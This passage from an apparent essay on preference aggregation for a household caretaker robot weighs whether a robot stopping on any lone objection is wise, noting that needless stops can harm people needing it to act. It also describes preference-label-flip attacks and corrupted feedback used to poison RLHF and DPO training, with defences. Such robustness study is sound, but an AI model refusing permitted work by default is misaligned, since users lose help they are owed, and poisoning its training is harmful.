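The method works less well with other combination rules. Under the product, the neighbour can get around the discount by objecting under two names, as in the earlier example of a repeated claim. Under the maximum or a headcount, discounting backfires because, after discounting, a source with r = 0.5 gives every model a degree of at least 0.5 and so counts as an objector whatever it reports. A robot that counts objections should exclude unreliable sources instead of discounting them.

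Someone also has to choose r. It could be based on past accuracy, but that has the same weakness as checking the neighbour's record. Starting every newcomer at a low r makes new false identities less useful, but also means ignoring a new member of the household for a while.

### A median for learned preferences

The median-based method of Kleine Buening and colleagues applies the same idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. As in their other examples, each labeller values an action as a weighted sum of its features. The method chooses a policy, which is a rule for selecting actions, in five steps:

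1. For each labeller, find the weights that make that person's answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller answered by.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature separately. Collect the medians from every possible pick.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected value under any of these medians.
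5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 guards against estimation error, while the median guards against extreme reports. In the earlier example, one of eleven labellers reversed the decision by pretending to care about a feature that no one cared about. With enough data, the other ten labellers' weights on that feature are 0, so the median is 0 and the lie has no effect.

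The guarantee against lying requires the average feature values of the available policies to form a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. This means the robot must be able to set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. A robot that can cut any amount of hedge and paint any amount of fence meets this condition, but a robot with time for only one job does not. The table shows why this condition matters.

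| | Weight on the hedge | Weight on the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sister | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Son, honest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Son, lying | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Median, son honest | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Median, son lying | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the robot has time for only one job, the son's lie switches it from the hedge to the fence, which he prefers. If it has time for both, it does both whether or not he lies, because every median is positive.

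With exact estimates and a box centred on zero, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It pushes a feature as high as possible if the median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so the strength of people's preferences doesn't affect the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a related result for ordinary training on human feedback, which converges to a strategy-proof rule that decides issue by issue if labellers can lie about which option they prefer but not about how strongly.

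Real estimates are never exact, so the guarantee is approximate. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a labeller can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring constants and logarithms. As in the payment scheme of Landolt and colleagues, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The factor κ measures how well the comparisons cover every policy the system might choose, since a lie could lead it to choose any of them. Labellers can't influence κ because it depends on the questions, not the answers.

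The method also limits lost welfare if everyone is honest or follows a dominant strategy. With k labellers, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) plus a term that grows as k√(d/n). The first term shrinks only as the group grows, so the result is more useful to a company with thousands of labellers than to a household of five. To keep the second term small, each labeller in a larger group must answer many more questions.

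The first part also assumes that the median approaches the average in a large group. That may not hold when a few people feel much more strongly than the rest. If nine people in ten gain 0.1 from a cut hedge and the tenth loses 1, the median is 0.1 but the average is -0.01.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method under which groups can still gain by misreporting, but the gain is limited in equilibrium, and every group does best to name its real favourite.

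### Learning from partly corrupted answers

Another approach is to study how much damage a limited number of false answers can do, whatever people's motives. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into two kinds. One assumes a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic, and the other prepares for the worst case and tends to be too conservative.

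*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) belongs to the first family. Its method estimates how likely each preference label is to be reversed. If the model of reversals is right and there is enough data, training on the corrupted labels leads to the same result as training on clean ones. But a manipulator has no reason to corrupt labels in the way the model assumes.

*CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests in which up to 30% of labels were reversed at random. Every method got worse as the share rose, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the reversals. Random reversals are a mild test because they don't all push the model in one direction, unlike the false ratings that Hillel and colleagues studied.

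*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers deliberately reversed preference labels. In a simple class of models, reversing a label shifts the training signal by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two answers are, so the designer can calculate before training how much damage each reversal could do. The main method removes the pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, as many as the attacker might have reversed, without trying to work out which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

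They tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attack targeted the most dangerous pairs, removing them reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing pairs helped much less against an attack designed to produce a particular behaviour. A penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.1296, and also removing pairs lowered this only to 0.1176.

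The designer must also know the largest number of labels an attacker could have reversed. If the figure is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. In tests with smaller attacks, the defences sometimes did more harm than the attack, partly because the most dangerous pairs are those whose answers differ most, and these can also reveal the most about what people want. A caretaker that discarded its most influential reports would similarly lose strong objections, including sincere ones.

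Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume an attacker can change a share ε of the data in any way. They study several agents with different preferences and measure how far the result is from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. The error is roughly proportional to ε if the data cover every relevant policy well, and to √ε if the coverage is thinner. If 1% of the data is corrupted, these values are 0.01 and 0.1, before constants. Their methods for both cases require an impractical amount of computation, so they also study a weaker kind of equilibrium.

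These bounds suit large datasets in which most people are honest. But in a household of five, one liar supplies 20% of the answers, and √0.2 is already about 0.45.

### What false identities do to a count

All the counting rules assume that each report comes from a different person. If one person can send several reports, their effect depends on what the robot counts.

| Rule | Extra false objectors | Extra false supporters |
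|---|---|---|
| Block if at least m people object | Can block | Have no effect |
| Act if at least m people accept | Have no effect | Can clear the action |
| Follow the majority | Can block | Can clear the action |

Everaere and colleagues similarly find that if the quota is a share of the group, a subgroup that repeats itself often enough can impose its view. If the quota is a fixed number, repetition can only add outcomes to the merged list. A designer who worries most about suppressed objections should therefore let a fixed number of objections block the robot, and accept that someone could reach that number with false identities.

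Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, ask which voting rules ensure that nobody gains by casting the same vote several times and nobody loses by voting. Under such a rule, a second identical vote can't make the result better or worse for the person who casts it. If people are never indifferent between two results, the second vote must leave the result unchanged.

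Few rules pass this test. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on strategy-proof rules under which any combination of jobs can win. It assumes that people judge each job separately, so wanting the hedge cut doesn't depend on whether the robot also paints the fence. Under these conditions, duplicate votes are useless only if each job needs either one supporter or unanimous support. Requiring unanimity brings back the single-person veto that the headcount was supposed to replace, and under any quota in between, people can gain from duplicate votes.

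Under a single-person veto, a voter gains nothing from duplicate identities, because one objection already blocks the job. But the veto gives little protection against an outsider like the neighbour, who has no legitimate vote and needs only one false identity to block the job.

The problem is harder when people's wishes for different jobs interact, as when someone would like either job done but not both on the same afternoon because of the noise. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no rule can then have both properties and also meet three further conditions: any combination of jobs can win, all jobs are treated alike, and the result depends only on each person's favourite combination.

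A similar pattern appears when the robot decides how much to cut. Suppose each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Median rules are then strategy-proof, but only some of them also resist false identities, according to *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019). The target rule is one that does. If all the requests are on the same side of a fixed target, it picks the request closest to the target; otherwise, it picks the target itself. With a target of no cutting, the robot cuts only as much as the most reluctant person wants.

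### Using the default as an anchor

If the robot can put an upper bound on the number of false identities, it can also use rules such as the one in *Safe Voting* (2020), which discards some of the votes furthest from the status quo. Suppose seven reports ask the robot to cut 0, 0, 0, 20, 25, 100 and 100 centimetres, and up to two may be false. The median is 20. Because this is above the default of 0, the robot drops the two highest reports and recalculates the median. The new median is 0, so it leaves the hedge alone.

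According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), with this kind of protection, real voters can still change the status quo until about a third of all voters are false. For example, if nine real people want a change and three false identities oppose it, the robot discards three votes for change, in case those are the false ones, and the change still wins by six to three. With eight real people and four false identities, a third of the total, the same procedure gives a four-to-four tie, and nothing changes.

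These rules protect the default, so they would help against the gardening firm, which wants the robot to act. They would also make it easier for a neighbour who wants the hedge left alone to get that outcome.

### Identity checks and copied reports

A household can exclude invented people fairly easily, because the robot can give each member a code and count nobody else. This also keeps out the neighbour, unless he persuades or pays a real member to object for him.

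A service open to the public is harder to protect. If its checks catch 95% of false accounts and a block takes three objections, a manipulator needs about 60 attempts on average, which software can easily make if attempts are free. Charging for each vote would discourage this. Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention blockchain projects that deter duplicates by making participation costly and then pay people for voting.

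Identity checks don't detect copied reports. Suppose the neighbour tells the son, the daughter and the sister that the owner treasures the hedge, and all three sincerely pass this on to the robot. Even if the robot has verified all three people, a headcount with m = 3 would block the job on the basis of a single source.

The robot can ask each person what they saw or heard for themselves, and it can look for shared mistakes. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a common source, because people who know the truth will agree anyway. If two people each get 10 out of 100 checkable questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question, they should share about one mistake. If they share eight, they probably have a common source, and the robot could count them as one.

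This test needs far more checkable questions than most households would tolerate, and a manipulator with several false identities can give each identity different mistakes. Taking the minimum of the degrees makes copies harmless, but it lets a single source decide what the robot does if that source is confident enough.

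## When an unverified objection should still stop the agent

Suppose the owner's sister is the only one of five people who objects to cutting the hedge, and the robot can't tell whether she means it. If the robot needs two objections before it stops, or goes by the median, it will cut the hedge even if she would be heartbroken. A veto is meant to protect a lone honest objector, but a rule that uses only the reports can't ignore a lone false objection without also ignoring an honest one, because the five reports are the same in both cases.

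### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose overriding a genuine objection does a harm H of 100, and stopping for a false one causes a loss L of 5. The robot loses nothing if it stops for a genuine objection or ignores a false one. If q is the probability that an objection is genuine, the robot's expected loss is qH when it goes ahead and (1 − q)L when it stops. Stopping is better when

q > L/(H + L),

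which is 5/105 here, or about 0.048. With these losses, the robot should stop even if it thinks nine objections in ten are false.

The robot needs the rates of genuine and false objections to calculate q. The table is based on the assumption that genuine objections arise in 1% of cases and false ones in other cases.

| Cases with a false objection | q | Expected loss from going ahead | Expected loss from stopping |
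|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.048 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The robot should stop in the first row and go ahead in the last. The threshold is 20% because overriding one genuine objection does as much harm as stopping for 20 false ones.

The robot may also be able to check an objection, at a loss of c. A check that always gives the right answer is worthwhile when c is below the smaller of the two expected losses, which is 4.5 in the first row and 2.0 in the last. If the check is wrong one time in ten, for genuine and false objections alike, the first-row limit falls to 3.2.

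### When the robot doesn't know q

The case for a veto rule began with designers who have no trustworthy probabilities, so they have no trustworthy estimate of q either. If the robot knows nothing about q, it could lose 100 by going ahead and at most 5 by stopping, so it should stop under both Wald's criterion and minimax regret. When nothing is known about q, both criteria therefore support the single veto whenever H is larger than L.

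If the robot treats possibility degrees as upper limits on probabilities, setting θ at 0.048 makes it stop whenever the probability of a genuine objection might be high enough to justify stopping. A θ of 0.5, the value in most of the garden examples, would suit a case where H and L are equal, but it is far too high when the harm is 20 times as large as the loss.

Even a good estimate of q may not last, because manipulators respond to what the robot does. If the robot has always ignored lone objections, few people have bothered to invent them. Once it begins stopping for them, the share of honest objections will fall below the share in its records.

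Suppose a liar gains 10 when the robot stops and loses 1 by making the objection. Lying is worthwhile if the robot stops for more than 10% of lone objections. If potential liars are plentiful and the robot always stops, false objections will arise in more than 20% of cases, and the robot would do better to ignore all lone objections. But if it ignores them all, nobody has a reason to lie, so the remaining objections are genuine and it should stop. In equilibrium, false objections arise in 20% of cases and the robot stops for a random 10% of lone objections, so it overrides 90% of genuine ones. If a liar lost 5 instead of 1, the robot could stop for half of lone objections, which is a good argument for penalties that fall only on liars.

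In a household with few potential liars, false objections may never reach 20% of cases, so the robot can commit to stopping. A public service can't assume that false objections will stay that rare.

### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot can avoid some needless stops by asking better questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study a robot that changes nothing unless it knows its user permits the change. It sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked. A robot under the veto rule behaves much the same way when it knows nothing about an objection.

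In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The alternatives all go through a closed door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. The room has a third box and another door, but the robot's best route never involves them, whatever the user permits. It therefore needs to ask only about the carpet, the first door and two of the boxes. It can respect an objection to moving the third box, even a false one, without taking a worse route.

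The robot may interrupt the user once to ask about a limited number of features, which it chooses by minimax regret. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 simulated floor plans with ten carpets each. A faster method that added features greedily often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but did worse when it could ask about more and many carpets mattered. A badly chosen question can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes nothing without permission.

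*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, 2012) shows how few questions may matter. Its system could ask about any of 1,000 combinations of situation and action, but it asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about a small number. Its minimax-regret policies also came much closer to the user's real optimum than policies that maximised the worst case, which is some evidence against the pessimistic rule even when everyone is honest.

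Neither method is designed for a user who lies. Zhang and colleagues assume that whatever the robot learns agrees with what the user really wants, so one false "no" locks a feature permanently. Each false answer can do more damage when the robot asks only a few questions.

The damage would be greatest when a robot knows of no permitted way to do its job. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) later studied this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot could stay where it is, but they reject this as "trivially safe" because the job would never get done. Instead, it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user. To choose its questions, it needs a prior probability that each feature is free, which a possibilistic robot may not have.

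Suppose there are two routes. Both change feature 1. One also changes feature 2, and the other also changes feature 3. The user allows the change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and the changes to features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. If the robot asks about feature 1 first, it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it picks the route most likely to be safe and starts with the feature most likely to get a "yes", it needs 2.24. Asking about feature 1 first is better because a "no" rules out both routes.

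That also makes the question about feature 1 the best one to lie about. One false "no" about feature 1 ends the job, whereas blocking it through the other two features would take two lies. Zhang and colleagues work out which sets of features are just enough to rule out every route, and use them to choose questions efficiently. A designer could use the same sets to count how many false objections would block a job and decide which answers to check most carefully.

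Sometimes the robot can remove the reason for an objection. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes changing the robot's surroundings to reduce side effects, alongside learning from users' feedback. If the sister says that the clippings would smother her herbs, the robot can cover the herbs and ask her again. If she still objects, she may have invented the reason, or she may have been too embarrassed to give the real one.

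### Limiting vetoes to the people affected

The robot could let people veto only the jobs that affect them. The sister could then veto work outside her own window, but the neighbour couldn't veto anything that stays on the owner's side of the boundary. This excludes many potential liars without weakening the protection of people who have a stake. The robot can also check whether someone is affected, for example by finding out whose window faces the hedge.

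A well-known theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) is an argument against giving people this kind of protection. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, states it in terms of protected domains, pairs of outcomes between which one person's preference decides. If people may have any preferences at all, no rule can both respect two people's protected domains and avoid ever choosing an outcome when everyone prefers a particular alternative.

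Suppose the robot has one tin of pink paint. It can paint the son's bedroom, paint the daughter's, or paint neither. The son loves pink, but would enjoy seeing his sister stuck with it even more. She hates pink, but would rather have it in her own room than watch him enjoy it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son | Daughter's room | His own room | Tin stays shut |
| Daughter | Tin stays shut | Her own room | Son's room |

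Each of the two people has the right to decide between painting their own room and leaving the tin shut. Her right rules out painting her room, and his rules out leaving the tin shut. The robot can then only paint his room, although both of them would rather it painted hers.

Mishra applies the theorem to AI systems that learn from several people's feedback and concludes that developers should align systems with particular groups, because no system can respect every user's private preferences. The theorem holds, but the paper's example doesn't show the conflict. In the example, two people rank three statements about a political party. One statement respects both protected domains and is one person's favourite, so the two people can't both prefer another statement.

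For a caretaker robot, this seems a weak reason to give up such limits. The conflict arises only when people care about what happens in each other's domain, and the result is a missed improvement, not a serious harm. The siblings could also agree that she gives up her veto if the robot leaves his room alone. The robot would have to ask each of them privately, in case one had pressured the other.

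Deciding who counts as affected is harder. The whole household looks at the hedge, and cutting it might reduce the neighbour's privacy. A definition narrow enough to exclude liars also excludes honest objectors.

### Stopping for a while

Instead of cancelling the job, the robot could stop for a day and have someone review the objection. Suppose the delay and the review together reduce the payoff by 0.5, and the review always gets the right answer. Stopping for the review is then worthwhile in every row of the earlier table. Even if someone raised a false objection in every case without a genuine one, q would be 0.01 and going ahead would lose 1 on average, so the robot should still stop for the day.

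The review can uncover a forged message, but it can't show whether the sister is sincere about her own feelings. The robot must then either accept her objection or override it, so it faces the original trade-off again.

The delay itself can also give a manipulator what they want. If the robot has to finish the hedge before a party on Saturday, a two-day stop starting on Friday has the same effect as a veto. The deputy Władysław Siciński set the precedent for the Polish liberum veto in 1652 by vetoing only an extension of the Sejm beyond its legal time limit.

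Reviews can also be slow. Until the early 1990s, any department head at IBM could veto a company-wide strategy, and the dispute then went up the hierarchy, often for several months. A temporary stop therefore needs a deadline for the review and a limit on how often one person can stop the same job.

### Irreversible actions and the choice of default

Trimming a hedge does less lasting harm than felling an apple tree, because the hedge grows back. If overriding a genuine objection to trimming does a harm of only 10, the robot should stop only when q exceeds 5/15, or about 0.33. With q at 0.09, it should trim the hedge but leave the tree standing, because overriding a genuine objection to felling it does a harm of 100. A designer can express this by setting a lower θ for irreversible actions.

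Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2018 study. They allow for "revertible" features, which the robot may change if it restores them by the end of the task. For example, it might open a door as long as it closes it again. The robot asks whether it may open the door at all and whether it may dirty the carpet, but not whether it may leave the door open, because closing it takes only one extra step. But restoring a feature doesn't always undo the harm. If a cat slips out while the door is open, closing the door won't bring it back.

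Stopping can also have irreversible consequences. If the hedge has a disease that will soon spread to the rest of the garden, leaving it alone is no safer than cutting it.

A designer can also choose a default, such as asking the owner, that gives manipulators less to gain. People who want the hedge kept tall then gain from a veto only when the owner agrees with them or takes too long to reply.

The designer could even make the default unpleasant for everyone, for instance by having each veto trigger an hour-long household meeting. People with mild objections would probably let the job go ahead. But honest objectors would have to sit through the meeting too, and if this raised the loss from a needless stop to 20, the robot should stop only when q is at least 0.17. In some disputes, every default rewards someone. If people disagree about whether to touch the hedge at all, doing nothing gives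 one side what it wants.

### Whether to keep the single veto

The best reason to keep the veto is that other people's reports may contain no evidence against a lone objector. The four people who say they wouldn't mind a cut hedge are describing their own feelings, so overruling the sister by headcount treats their answers about themselves as if they contradicted hers. The veto also protects her without requiring anyone to estimate how often people lie.

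Removing the veto does not end manipulation either. In 1793 a Sejm met at Grodno under rules that suspended the liberum veto, and it ratified the second partition of Poland under duress from Russia and Prussia. One deputy's veto might not have withstood that pressure either, but under those rules a majority was enough to ratify the partition.

The best reason to abandon the single-veto rule is that some people need the robot to act. A needless stop might plausibly do a harm of only 5 when the robot is trimming a hedge, but not when it is bringing someone medicine. If the harm is instead 100, the same as for ignoring a genuine objection, the robot should stop only when an objection is more likely to be genuine than false. Under the rule, a single veto would stop it regardless, and the patient couldn't prevent this because nobody can veto inaction. The rule guarantees that the robot won't take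 an action someone disapproves of, but this doesn't protect a person harmed by its inaction.

A veto that people abuse may not survive. Polish reformers got around the liberum veto by holding Sejms under special rules, and one of these Sejms abolished it in the constitution of 1791. A household whose robot never finishes a job would probably switch the veto off, and honest objectors would lose their protection.

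Letting one person's objection stop the robot is easiest to defend when the action could do lasting harm to someone with a clear stake, the group is small enough that false objections stay rare, and nobody urgently needs the robot to act. A household of five could reasonably let any member stop the robot from felling the apple tree. A public service that gave every account the same power might hardly ever act, so it should usually respond to a lone objection with a quick review instead.
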